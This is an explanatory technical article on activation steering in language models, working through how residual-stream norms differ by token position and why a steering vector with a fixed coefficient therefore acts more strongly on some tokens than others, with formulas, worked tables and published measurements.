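# How the strength of a fixed steering vector varies with token position

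## Steering vectors, activation norms and the meanings of strength

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by adding a vector to its internal activations while it runs, without changing its weights. To make a model less sycophantic, for example, someone finds a direction in activation space associated with sycophancy, multiplies it by a chosen coefficient, and subtracts the result at some layer. The coefficient is commonly the same for every token, but some activations are much longer vectors than others, so the same steering vector may overwhelm the activation at one token and barely change it at the next. Knowing how a transformer processes text helps explain this difference, and why people often mean different things by the "strength" of steering.

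### Positions, layers and the residual stream

A transformer, the kind of network behind most current language models, processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2's tokenizer, for example, splits "Weddings" into "W", "edd" and "ings". A token's position is its place in the sequence, counted from 0. Position 0 often holds a special marker that the tokenizer puts in front of every text. The model keeps a vector for each position, with 1,600 entries in GPT-2-XL, and passes it through a stack of layers.

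Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. Every layer contains an attention part and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), each of which takes its input from the stream and adds its output back in. The stream at any depth is therefore the sum of the token's original embedding (the vector the model looks up for that token at the start) and everything earlier layers have added. The MLP works on each position separately. Attention moves information between positions, and in the decoder models that generate text, it does so only from earlier tokens to later ones. An activation h is the residual stream at one position and one layer. Its norm r is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.

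Text generation has two phases, which *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of memory management for language models, calls prefill and decode. During prefill, the model processes the whole prompt in one or a few passes. At every layer, attention computes a key and a value for each token, and the model stores both in a key-value cache. The key helps determine how much weight later tokens give to this one, and the value is what they receive from it. During decode, the model runs only the newest token through the layers at each step. It compares that token's query with all the cached keys, adds one more key and value per layer to the cache, and picks the next token. With the cache, the model doesn't have to process the earlier text again at every step, but the cache gets large, about 40 GiB for a 128,000-token prompt in the survey's example of a 70-billion-parameter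 model.

An experimenter can steer the prompt and the answer differently, because the model processes prompt tokens together and generated tokens one at a time. Steering at one position also affects later positions, because the layers above the steered one compute keys and values from the altered residual stream, and the cache keeps them. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) describes a second route, in which steering changes which tokens the model picks and those tokens become part of the context for everything after them.

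### What the layers receive

Layers do not work on the residual stream directly. In the design that *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) describes as the current standard, called pre-norm, each part of a layer receives a normalized copy of the stream and adds its output to the original, unnormalized one:

a = h + Attention(Norm(h))

h_next = a + MLP(Norm(a))

(The first line omits the normalized streams of earlier positions, which attention also uses.) The model normalizes the stream once more after the last layer, before computing next-token probabilities from it. The original transformer instead used a post-norm design, Norm(x + Module(x)), where Module is either attention or the MLP. This design resets the scale of the stream itself after every addition.

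In a pre-norm model, nothing resets the scale of the residual stream. In *Peri-LN*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained models of 400 million to 3.2 billion parameters with different placements of the normalization and tracked the variance of the activations. The variance stayed roughly constant across layers with post-norm, but with pre-norm it came to grow exponentially with depth during training. Growth was closer to linear in a third arrangement, used by Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, which also normalizes each module's output before adding it to the stream. Even then, the stream keeps whatever norm the additions give it. How much this norm differs between token positions, rather than layers, has to be measured.

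Many models normalize with RMSNorm, which Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed as a cheaper version of the older LayerNorm. For an activation with d entries, the i-th output is

RMSNorm(h)ᵢ = gᵢ · hᵢ / RMS(h), where RMS(h) = √((h₁² + h₂² + … + h_d²) / d)

and gᵢ is a gain that the model learns in training. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries first; RMSNorm skips that step. Since RMS(h) equals r/√d, the vector always has length √d before the gains apply, whatever its length was going in. Doubling h doubles RMS(h) too, and the output does not change. The next layer therefore receives the direction of the stream and loses its norm, which is why a vector of fixed length counts for less when someone adds it to a longer activation.

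Elhage and colleagues leave normalization out of their analysis because one can fold it into the neighbouring weights "up to a variable scaling". This simplification is sensible for their purpose, but it omits the scaling that makes the strength of a steering vector with a constant coefficient vary with token position.

### From two prompts to a steering direction

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) introduced activation addition, which needs only a pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". The experimenter runs the model on each prompt, records the residual stream at a chosen layer, and subtracts the second recording from the first. The experimenter then multiplies the difference by an "injection coefficient" and adds the result to the residual stream while the model processes the user's prompt. Adding a wedding vector at the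 best layer of GPT-2-XL raised the share of completions containing words about weddings from about 2% to more than 90%.

A prompt usually has several tokens, so this difference is a short sequence of vectors, one for each position. Turner and colleagues added the sequence starting at the front of the user's prompt, so tokens past its end received no direct addition. Position 0 received none either, because both prompts begin with the same marker and the difference there is zero. Adding the vectors later in the prompt steered more strongly, but an addition at the last position reliably broke the model's syntax. They suggest this may be because attention could not then integrate the addition.

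Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built their steering vector from multiple-choice questions about a behaviour such as sycophancy or refusal. They appended to each question either the answer letter that matches the behaviour or the one that does not, and recorded the activation at that letter. They then averaged the differences over many such pairs, which gives a less noisy vector than a single pair would. During generation they added this vector at every position after the user's prompt, with the same multiplier each time, although the activations differ from position to position. They suspected that steering every position limits how strongly one can steer before the text degrades, and that steering fewer, well-chosen positions might give a better trade-off between steering strength and text quality.

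Most later work builds its direction in much the same way. Let μ₊ be the mean activation over texts that show the behaviour and μ₋ the mean over texts that do not, both at the same layer. The steering direction is their difference, rescaled to length 1:

s = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖

Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, for instance, use 256 pairs of completions and take the activations at the last token of the prompt. The negative texts can express the opposite of the trait or simply be a random lot without it, and the two choices generally give different directions. Underneath the procedure lies the assumption that models represent traits of this kind as directions at all, which researchers call the linear representation hypothesis. Fixed addition then replaces the activation at each steered position by

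h' = h + αs

with the same coefficient α every time.

Papers differ in whether they rescale their vectors. *Steering Awareness* (2025) deliberately leaves them at the length the subtraction gives, so a multiplier m amounts to α = m‖μ₊ − μ₋‖, which depends on the data. Panickssery and colleagues rescaled their vectors to a common length across behaviours but kept the differences in length between layers. A coefficient of 2 therefore can't be compared directly between papers.

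### Four things called strength

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, use "strength" to mean the coefficient α, which the experimenter sets. This coefficient is easy to report but hard to interpret alone. In *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (2025), a study of steering verb tense and aspect, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model responded to coefficients between 5 and 25, while a Qwen model of similar size needed 100 to 250. The paper attributes the difference to the larger norms of Qwen's activations. The same arithmetic applies to two tokens of one text if their activations differ in norm.

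Dividing by the norm gives the relative strength, α/r. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) defines strength this way, as a fraction of the norm of the activation being steered, because one fixed α could be negligible at one site and overwhelming at another. Turner and colleagues had earlier divided the norm of their steering vector by the norm of the stream at each position, and were surprised by the result. Their "Anger" minus "Calm" vector worked at a coefficient of 10, which made its norm nearly ten times that of the activations it was added to. They roughly estimated that about 90% of the normalized stream then came from the vector and the rest from the prompt. GPT-2-XL still wrote readable but abusive sentences.

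A third quantity is the concept score, the cosine of the angle between an activation and the steering direction. It runs from −1 to 1. Before steering it is c = ⟨h, s⟩/r, where ⟨h, s⟩ is the dot product of the two vectors. After fixed addition it is

γ = (rc + α) / √(r² + 2αrc + α²)

where the denominator is the new norm. The score reached depends on the norm and also on where the activation pointed beforehand, as Aparin and Gaintseva note. Three invented tokens, all steered with α = 10, show how the quantities separate:

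| Norm r | Score before, c | Relative strength, α/r | Score after, γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.81 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The top two tokens have the same relative strength but end at quite different scores. The third has a tenth of that relative strength, and its direction barely changes. Adding the vector also lengthens the activation, from 20 to about 22.4 in the top row. Aparin and Gaintseva object to using a single coefficient because raising α changes both the angle and the norm, so an experimenter can't tell which of them produced an effect.

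People usually care about the change in behaviour, which researchers measure in quite different ways. Turner and colleagues counted wedding words and scored toxicity. Panickssery and colleagues measured the probability that the model gives to the answer letter matching the behaviour and, for free text, had GPT-4 rate each response from 1 to 10. This rating gives a whole response one number, so a response that starts out strongly steered and then drifts back could score the same as one that is mildly steered throughout.

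The same coefficient can also affect some behaviours much more than others. In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, with no system prompt, a multiplier of +1 at layer 13 raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83 and that of the answer showing a survival instinct from 0.35 to 0.63. The probability of the sycophantic answer fell instead, from 0.63 to 0.60. The vectors had the same length, the layer was the same, and every test had the model choose a letter after a question, so differences in norm are unlikely to account for much of the gap. Some directions work better than others. The starting point probably matters too. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) criticizes plain addition because it ignores how much of the behaviour is already present in a given context, so the experimenter does not fully control the result.

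Increasing α does not reliably strengthen steering. Taimeskhanov and colleagues analysed a simplified model in which each context has its own freely trained vector, and proved that as α grows, the probability of most tokens rises to a peak and then falls. Tokens unrelated to the target concept peak at a smaller α than tokens that belong to it, which leaves a middle range where steering favours the concept without collapsing the output onto a few words. The location of the peak depends on the context. Their model has no layers or positions, so it does not show how the effect changes along a text, though their experiments on eleven real language models support the rise and fall. If a good α for one context is too large for another, that is a reason to vary α regardless of activation norms. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) makes the more general point that a fixed vector can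 be reused across contexts, but its effect on the output depends on the activation it is added to and on the computation that follows.

Suppose someone steers a long answer by fixed addition, using the same α for every generated token. The relative strength at each token is α divided by that token's norm, so it varies only with the norm. The concept score depends on the norm and also on how far the token already points along s. Behaviour depends on α less directly, since the two-hundredth token attends to 199 steered tokens through the cache and would be affected by them even if it weren't steered itself. An experimenter who finds that steering fades or builds up towards the end of an answer could be seeing a change in any of these three quantities. The question is how each of them changes along a text while α stays constant, and whether it would be better to hold one of them constant instead.

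## What normalization does to an added vector of fixed length

Later layers receive only the direction of each activation, so a fixed vector's effect on them depends on how far adding it turns that direction. For a single token, basic trigonometry gives this angle.

### The score after fixed addition

Aparin and Gaintseva split the activation into a part along the steering direction s and a part at right angles to it:

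h = r (c s + √(1 − c²) v)

where v is a unit vector perpendicular to s. Adding αs changes only the first part:

h' = (rc + α) s + r√(1 − c²) v

By Pythagoras, the squared length of h' is (rc + α)² + r²(1 − c²), which simplifies to r² + 2rcα + α². Dividing the part along s by the whole length gives the formula already stated for the concept score:

γ = (rc + α) / √(r² + 2rcα + α²)

Dividing top and bottom by r gives a more telling version:

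γ = (c + α/r) / √(1 + 2c(α/r) + (α/r)²)

A token's new score depends on the coefficient and the token's norm only through their ratio, the relative strength, so doubling the norm has the same effect as halving the coefficient.

A cosine would be a poor measure if models stored much of a concept in the norm, so Aparin and Gaintseva tested whether they do. They trained linear classifiers to detect truthfulness, sentiment or toxicity from the activations of seven models. Rescaling the activations to length 1 barely lowered accuracy. For truthfulness in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 81.6% to 81.1%. A classifier given only the norm got 53.8%, close to chance.

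### Why the norm divides the effect

When α is small compared with r, the formula simplifies further. Write u = h/r for the activation scaled to length 1. After steering, the normalized activation is u + (α/r)s divided by its own length, and one over that length is roughly 1 − c(α/r). Multiplying out and dropping the squared terms leaves

h'/‖h'‖ ≈ u + (α/r)(s − cu)

The bracketed term is the part of s at right angles to the activation. The part along the activation only makes it longer or shorter, and normalization undoes that. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026), which proposes an architecture that tracks the norm separately, similarly observes that when a model's own layers add a vector parallel to the stream, the addition does not rotate the stream and mainly increases its norm.

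The factor α/r arises because normalization brings every activation to the same length. It shrinks a long activation more than a short one, and it shrinks the added vector by the same factor. When a vector of length 8 is added to an activation of length 560, normalization divides both by about 560. RMSNorm also multiplies by √d and the learned gains, but these are the same at every position, so they don't change the dependence on r. LayerNorm works the same way after subtracting the mean of the entries, which also removes any part of s that shifts all entries equally.

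*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) traced a loss of steering to this step in a real model. The study trained steering vectors for mathematical reasoning in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and the vectors at layers 23 and 24 did worse than those at neighbouring layers. The researchers then trained new vectors at each point between the MLP of layer 24 and the MLP of layer 25. Adding the vector after layer 25's input normalization largely restored performance. After that step, the activations of all tokens have about the same length, so a fixed vector is about equally large relative to each of them. Training could have lengthened the earlier vectors to make up for a large average norm, but not for norms that differ between tokens. The experiment doesn't show that uneven norms were the cause, because the normalization's learned gains might also have suppressed the directions that mattered.

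### One coefficient on five tokens

Take α = 8 and five invented tokens. The last column is the angle through which the addition turns the activation.

| Norm r | Score before, c | Relative strength, α/r | Score after, γ | Turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.62 | 39° |
| 40 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 11° |
| 560 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.8° |
| 40 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 12° |
| 40 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.38 | 11° |

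The top three rows differ only in norm. The same vector dominates the token in the first row, shifts the second slightly and barely changes the third. The small-push formula is accurate to the digits shown at r = 40 and r = 560, but at r = 10 it gives a score of 0.8, which overstates the effect.

The three tokens with a norm of 40 turn by nearly the same angle but finish at 0, 0.20 and 0.38 because their starting scores differ. The one that finishes at 0 started with a negative score, so the added vector only cancels its opposition to the concept. These three scores would still differ if every token had the same norm, so unequal scores along a text are not in themselves evidence of unequal norms. For a small push, the score rises by about (α/r)(1 − c²), where c is the starting score, so a token that starts at 0.9 gains only about a fifth as much as one that starts at 0.

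In real models, norms can differ by a larger factor than 560 and 40 do. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) reports that in Llama 3.1 8B, the norm at position 0 peaks at 310 times the usual size.

A single entry of the activation can produce such a gap, since the norm sums the squares of all entries. One huge entry increases the denominator of the normalization, which makes every other normalized entry smaller. *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) analyses this effect. When the researchers erased the huge entries at selected tokens, attention and the MLP wrote more strongly into the residual stream there. Amplifying those entries made both write more weakly.

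This complicates the third row of the table. Suppose one entry accounts for nearly all of the 560, and the remaining entries have a norm of 40. If s lies among those remaining entries, a push of 8 is still a fifth of their norm, and normalization shrinks both by the same factor. The next layer receives a scaled-down copy of a normally steered token, plus one enormous entry. The concept score correctly reflects how little the activation as a whole has moved, but it doesn't distinguish this case from one in which the norm is spread over thousands of entries.

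### Saturation

When α is much larger than r, however, the score approaches 1, and what remains of the original activation after normalization is at most about r/α. At α = 10r, a token that started at c = 0 has a score of 0.995, and doubling α raises this only to 0.999. The next layer then receives nearly the same input whatever the token was.

Tokens reach this state at different coefficients. For the three norms above, all starting from c = 0, the scores are:

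| Coefficient α | r = 10 | r = 40 | r = 560 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.014 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 0.93 | 0.18 |
| 2,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

At α = 100, the shortest activation has lost nearly all its original content, while the longest still has most of its own. The three become alike only when the coefficient is extreme, because the content that distinguished them is then lost.

In 2023, Turner and colleagues raised the coefficient of their "Anger" minus "Calm" vector in GPT-2-XL from 10 to 2,000 at the same layer, and the model still wrote readable sentences. They attributed this saturation to LayerNorm. Once the vector makes up most of the stream, multiplying it by 200 hardly changes what the later layers receive. Those layers also compute their outputs from normalized inputs, so what they add to the stream stays at its ordinary size, which is tiny compared with the vector.

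A vector made from two sentences about constantly discussing weddings, added at the same layer with a coefficient of only 100, ruined the output. Turner and colleagues said they did not know why. One plausible reason is that it covered more positions than the anger vector. The anger vector came from single words and covered only the start of the prompt, so later tokens kept their own activations, and normalization limited how much the steered tokens could influence them. The wedding sentences ran to seven words, so their vector overwrote most of an eight-word prompt.

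Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved what happens in the limit when someone steers every position. Because each layer adds its output to the stream, the steered activation before the final normalization is h + αs + R(α), where R(α) collects everything the later layers write. Each of those layers works on a normalized input, so its output can't exceed some bound that doesn't depend on α, and neither can the sum R(α). As α grows, αs outgrows both other terms. The scores for the next token, called logits, therefore approach

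Norm(s) Wᵀ

where W is the matrix that turns the last activation into one logit per vocabulary token. For large negative α the limit is Norm(−s) Wᵀ. Neither expression contains the prompt. With LayerNorm, the proof also needs s to have something left after the mean is subtracted.

Their measurements agree with this. On a million tokens of web text, the cross-entropy, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, rose on both sides of α = 0 and then levelled off, as it should if the output no longer depends on the input. At α = 200, the most probable next tokens for an "evil" direction included "horrifying" and "terror". The proposition doesn't give a value of α at which the limit is a good approximation, and the table above suggests that no single value works for a whole text. Taimeskhanov and colleagues propose searching for α only below the point where the output visibly degenerates.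 When norms are uneven, the shortest activations may well determine that maximum, and at that α the steering has barely affected the longest ones.

### How long the effect depends on the vector itself

Far below saturation, the vector stays in the stream at full length unless a later layer writes in the opposite direction, but its share of the stream shrinks as the activation grows. If the activation's norm rises from 40 at the steered layer to 160 near the top of the model, a vector of length 8 falls from a fifth of the norm to a twentieth. Whether this matters depends on when the vector has its effect. If the next layer or two responded to it by writing a lasting change to the stream, only the norm at the steered layer would matter.

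Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested this by adding a vector at one layer and subtracting it at a later one, which left the outputs of the layers in between in place. They used function vectors, which are averages of the outputs of a few attention heads while a model performs a task such as translating English into Spanish. The answers to the examples in the prompts were shuffled, so the examples no longer made the task clear and the vector had to restore it.

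Seven directions in Qwen2.5-7B and seven in Llama 3.1 8B produced a clear steering effect. In all fourteen cases, subtracting the vector soon after the layer where it was added removed the task-specific effect. Much of the effect remained only when the subtraction came at blocks 22 to 24 of Qwen's 28, or blocks 18 to 25 of Llama's 32. By then, unrelated comparison directions had also begun to affect the answer, so the remaining effect doesn't show that the model had built a task state of its own. For most of the network, the effect therefore depended on the vector staying in the residual stream, which makes the norm at later layers relevant too.

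In the two settings that Shih and colleagues examined most closely, these vectors were 77 times (Qwen) and 26 times (Llama) as long as the median difference between the activations for a correct prompt and a shuffled one. These ratios compare the vectors with a difference between two activations, not with the norm of either activation, so they are not relative strengths. Shrinking the vectors to the length of the median difference almost eliminated the effect. The experiments steered only the last token of the prompt and used short lexical tasks, so a smaller vector added throughout a long answer might behave differently.

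The subtraction test can also be read another way. If the layers in between have already cancelled part of the vector, subtracting all of it overshoots and pushes the activation the other way. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to take this seriously. In five of seven model families, each layer's contribution tends to partly oppose the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about −0.2 between the two. When a layer's contribution was scaled up or down, the next layer's opposition changed almost in proportion. The next layer removed everything the previous layer had added along some directions and added more along others. A steering direction could belong to either group.

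A layer's response to a small change in its input contains the same factor 1/r, because the input is normalized first. At a token with a very large norm, the next layer should therefore respond little to the vector and do little to remove it.

Patrawala and colleagues also found that the number of corrections per token rises by roughly one for every 1,000 tokens of context. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 12.4 corrections at a newline, 7.6 at the token "sustainability" and none at the marker that opens the text. The researchers measured the model's own contributions, not steering vectors, so applying the finding to steering is a guess. If it does apply, the same relative strength could have a different effect at position 50 than at position 5,000.

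### Normalization after the sublayer

The analysis so far assumes a plain pre-norm model. In Gemma 2, which also normalizes the output of each sublayer (attention part or MLP), the update in the notation of Kim and colleagues is

h_next = h + Norm(Module(Norm(h)))

Gemma's extra normalization does not normalize the running sum, although people sometimes call it post-norm. The next sublayer still normalizes its input, and the score formula holds as before. The original post-norm design gives every token about the same norm after each addition, so a fixed α would have nearly the same relative strength at every token.

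*Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the extra normalization confines each sublayer's contribution to a fixed ellipsoid, whose shape depends only on the learned parameters, and that this bounds how fast the stream can grow. A plain pre-norm model has no such bound. If the learned gains were all equal and the normalization added no offset, every contribution would have the same length, so steering could change the direction of what a later sublayer adds, but not its length.

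The vectors that later sublayers add could even out moderate differences in norm between tokens. Suppose 40 sublayers each add a vector of length 10, all at right angles to one another and to the original activation. Tokens that start with norms of 10 and 40 end with norms of about 64 and 75, so the relative strength of a steering vector of length 8 falls from 0.8 to about 0.12 for the first token and from 0.2 to about 0.11 for the second. A token that starts with a norm of 560 ends at about 564 and remains almost unsteered.

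Aparin and Gaintseva found that norms varied much more in Gemma 2 9B than in the Llama and Qwen models at most layers, and they had to search a far wider range of coefficients to reach a given average score. They suspect the placement of the normalization is responsible, but they didn't test this. Limiting the length of each contribution is at least compatible with a wide spread of norms, because the length of the sum also depends on the contributions' directions. Forty vectors of length 10 add up to a length of 400 if they all point the same way, about 63 if they are all at right angles to each other, and much less if they cancel.

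Gahtan and colleagues report a peak of 11 times at position 0 in Gemma 3 12B, compared with 310 times in Llama. Bounded contributions may help explain the smaller peak, but the two models differ in many other ways. A factor of 11 would still reduce a relative strength of 0.2 to about 0.02.

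## How activation norms vary with token position

The first token of a text has the most extreme activation norm. In *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026) measured this norm at several layers of two models, using eight prompts that all began with the usual start-of-text token.

| After layer | Llama-3.2-3B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
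| Embedding | 1.1 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 20 | 6 |
| 5 | 594 | 265 |
| 11 | 593 | 265 |
| 20 | 595 | 269 |
| Last (27 or 31) | 248 | 326 |

In both models, the norm at position 0 is about 14 times that of a typical later token at the same layer. The typical norm is therefore about 42 in Llama and 19 in Mistral. The first token's norm did not vary between prompts. Position 0 can attend only to itself, so its activation depends only on the token there, which is the same start marker in every prompt.

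The factor of 14 depends on the model and the layer. Gahtan and colleagues found a peak of 310 in Llama 3.1 8B, at layer 2. The first token reaches its full norm within a few layers and stays there, while the norms of other tokens keep growing with depth, so the ratio should be largest just after the first token's norm jumps. It should be smaller in the middle and later layers, where people more often steer.

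### How early layers create the large norm

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the jump to one or two early sublayers. In Llama 2 7B, the jump comes from the second layer's MLP, which writes enormous values into a few entries of the activation. Later layers add far smaller values to those entries, so the enormous values persist until the second-to-last layer's MLP writes values of similar size and opposite sign.

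The MLP in these models multiplies two linear projections of its input together, after passing one of them through a smooth function. For the affected tokens that function changes almost nothing, so each output entry is a quadratic function of the normalized input x. In the few entries that become enormous, a single direction dominates:

outputₖ ≈ λₖ ⟨t, x⟩²

Here t is a "trigger" direction of length 1, and λₖ is an unusually large number that the weights determine. The affected entries share nearly the same t, so a token whose vector points along t gets enormous values in all of them at once, in nearly fixed proportions. Most tokens have almost no component along t, and squaring makes that small component even smaller.

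The first token points along t because of what attention does at position 0. With only itself to attend to, the token gets an attention weight of 1, and the whole attention part reduces to one fixed linear map. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, add that the result is also longer than at other positions, because averaging different vectors shortens them. They model the value vectors as having length 1 and a common component a along some shared direction. If the attention weights are pᵢ, the expected squared length of the output is

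a² + (1 − a²) Σ pᵢ²

At position 0, the sum and the length are both 1. With equal weights on n tokens, the sum is 1/n and the length falls towards a as n grows. Real attention weights are far from equal, but the measured norms still fall. In Llama 3.1 8B without its start marker, the norm of the first layer's attention output drops from 0.87 at position 0 to 0.63 at position 16 and 0.59 at position 64. The MLPs of the first two layers greatly amplify this modest difference.

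Which token comes first seems to matter little in Llama and Qwen models. Sun and colleagues tried every token in the vocabulary at position 0 in seven of these models, and at least 98% of the tokens produced the enormous values. But when Peng and colleagues removed the start marker from Mistral-7B, the share of attention heads that strongly favoured position 0 fell from 87% to 2%. They attribute this to training with sliding-window attention, under which later tokens can no longer attend to the first one, so the model never learned to recognize the position itself.

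The evidence on Llama-3.2-1B conflicts. Ruscio and colleagues found that replacing the start marker with an uncommon token suppressed attention to position 0, but Peng and colleagues found that removing the marker made little difference after the first two layers. The two groups measured attention differently, which may explain the disagreement. The test of the whole vocabulary suggests that position matters more than token identity, although it did not include Llama-3.2-1B.

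Periods and newlines can develop the same enormous values. Sun and colleagues found that in early layers these tokens attend mostly to themselves, whatever comes before them. This resembles what happens at position 0 and pushes them towards the same trigger direction. How often it happens depends on the model. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai and colleagues, 2024) reports that in Llama 2 a delimiter can develop these values as well as the first token. When they tested Llama 3.1 8B on two short sentences, each ending in a period, only the start marker had them. A delimiter with a huge norm would complicate steering more than the first token does, because it could appear anywhere, including in the middle of an answer.

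### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that draws much of the attention from later tokens, regardless of its meaning. Attention weights add up to 1, so a head must attend to something even when it has nothing useful to contribute. Guo and colleagues found that in heads with a sink, the sink token's value vector is much smaller than those of other tokens. Attending to it therefore adds little to the residual stream.

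A first token whose activation vector has a few very large entries suits this purpose well, because after normalization the vector is nearly the same in every text. The keys computed from it are therefore nearly constant too, and an attention head can learn queries that match them.

However, sinks can form without the enormous values. Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters, changing one design choice at a time. They tracked the largest single entry of the activations, which largely determines the norm at these tokens. When they also normalized each sublayer's output, as Gemma 2 does, the largest entry fell from 3,818 to 520, while their measure of how common sinks are fell only from 46.0% to 44.7%. Because the rest of the design stayed the same, this is better evidence that normalizing the outputs limits the first token's norm than the comparison of Llama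 with Gemma.

*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (Chen, Lin and Yao, 2026) suggests that models learn a huge norm at the first token because it damps gradients during training, even if the attention sink itself doesn't need one. Every later token that attends to the first one also sends part of its training gradient back there. In the models Chen and colleagues examined, the gradient at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times as large as at other early tokens. Normalization divides a gradient by roughly the norm of the activation it passes back through, so a large norm makes the gradient smaller. When they trained models with another way of damping these gradients, the sinks remained but the enormous activations largely disappeared. If this explanation is right, models learn a large norm at the first token because of the same factor, 1/r, that makes a steering vector ineffective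 there.

An experiment on GPT-2 also tests the link with normalization. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 models while replacing their normalization steps one by one. Each replacement divides every token's activations by the same fixed number instead of by a quantity computed from that token. In ordinary GPT-2 Medium, the first token's norm jumps from about 500 to 3,600 at layer 3. In the version without normalization, it stays between about 300 and 500 at every layer, much closer to the norms of the other tokens.

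The fine-tuning included a penalty on uneven norms, which could have produced this result by itself, but Baroni and colleagues saw the same change without the penalty. The share of heads with a sink at the first token fell only from 55.3% to 45.3%, which again suggests that sinks do not depend on a huge norm. In such a model, the next layer would receive a fixed steering vector at the same size at every position, whatever the norm of the activations.

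### Prompt tokens and generated tokens

Beyond the first token, the most useful measurements come from Aparin and Gaintseva. They ran seven models on ten collections of text, including news, stories, scientific papers and code, and computed the coefficient of variation of the norms, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. These are the averages over the ten collections, at 75% of each model's depth:

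| Model | Generated tokens | All prompt tokens | Last prompt token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 11.0% | 478.8% | 7.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 12.5% | 140.0% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 13.7% | 220.6% | 7.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 15.4% | 365.3% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 15.7% | 149.6% | 8.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 21.1% | 99.6% | 52.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 89.6% | 126.1% | 8.8% |

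The middle column makes prompts look wildly uneven, but a single token can produce figures like these. Suppose a prompt has n tokens, one with m times the norm of the others, which are all equal. The coefficient of variation is then

(m − 1)√(n − 1) / (n + m − 1)

If the first token's norm is m = 14 times the norm shared by all the other tokens, the coefficient of variation across positions is 172% for a prompt of 20 tokens, 114% for 100 tokens and 41% for 1,000 tokens. Pooling positions therefore gives a number that depends heavily on the first token and the length of the prompt. Aparin and Gaintseva's plots by position are consistent with this. In the Llama and Qwen models, the first token differs clearly from the rest, and the variation levels off after the first few tokens.

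Whatever the mix of norms, a pooled coefficient of variation of 479% is possible only if the largest norm is at least about 94 times the smallest. If the first token of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is the outlier, its norm must therefore stand out at this depth by far more than the factor of 14 in Llama-3.2-3B.

Pooling can also make α too large when someone sets it as a fraction of the average norm over a prompt. In a prompt of 20 tokens where one outlier has 14 times the norm of the others, the average is 1.65 times the ordinary norm, so α is 65% too large for the other 19 tokens. Using the median instead of the average would avoid this.

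Generated tokens do not include position 0, and in most of the instruction-tuned models their average norm is nearly constant across positions. The low coefficients of variation also limit how often periods or newlines can be outliers in generated text. If one generated token in 100 had 14 times the usual norm, the coefficient of variation would be 114%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's is 12.5%, which allows only about one such token in 10,000 if the ten collections behave alike.

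The base version of Llama 3.1 8B is a clear exception, at 89.6%. It has the same architecture and size as the instruction-tuned version and a similar figure on prompts, so the difference probably lies in the text it generates or in how it processes that text. One token in 200 with 14 times the usual norm would produce about 86%, but so could a broad spread of norms across all tokens. In the first case, a fixed steering vector would have about the same relative strength at nearly every token and be much weaker at a few, while in the second its relative strength would vary throughout the text.

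Gemma-2-9B-it is the other exception, mainly in its prompts. The norm of its last prompt token varies by 17% across biomedical questions and by 88% across scientific papers, whereas Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's varies by 5% to 13% in each of the ten collections. On generated tokens, Gemma's variation is 21.1%, much closer to that of the other models. Gahtan and colleagues did not find Gemma 3's unusual norm effects in models of similar design that were untrained or only briefly trained, so if Gemma 2 resembles Gemma 3, the placement of its normalization can't fully explain its variation.

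### Longer texts

Most of these measurements cover short texts. Baroni and colleagues used sequences of up to 512 tokens, and Peng and colleagues stopped at 64. The literature seems to offer only indirect evidence about the residual stream's norm over many thousands of tokens, or beyond the length a model was trained on.

Li, Boduljak and Zhou (2025), in *On Vanishing Variance in Transformer Length Generalization*, found that attention outputs become more alike as texts get longer. They measured the standard deviation of one entry of the attention output in the first layer of Llama-3.2-1B over 100 texts of the same length. The standard deviation fell roughly as one over the square root of the length for random tokens without position information, and it also fell clearly for real sentences. This happens because attention spreads its weight over more tokens as a text grows, so the differences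 between them average out.

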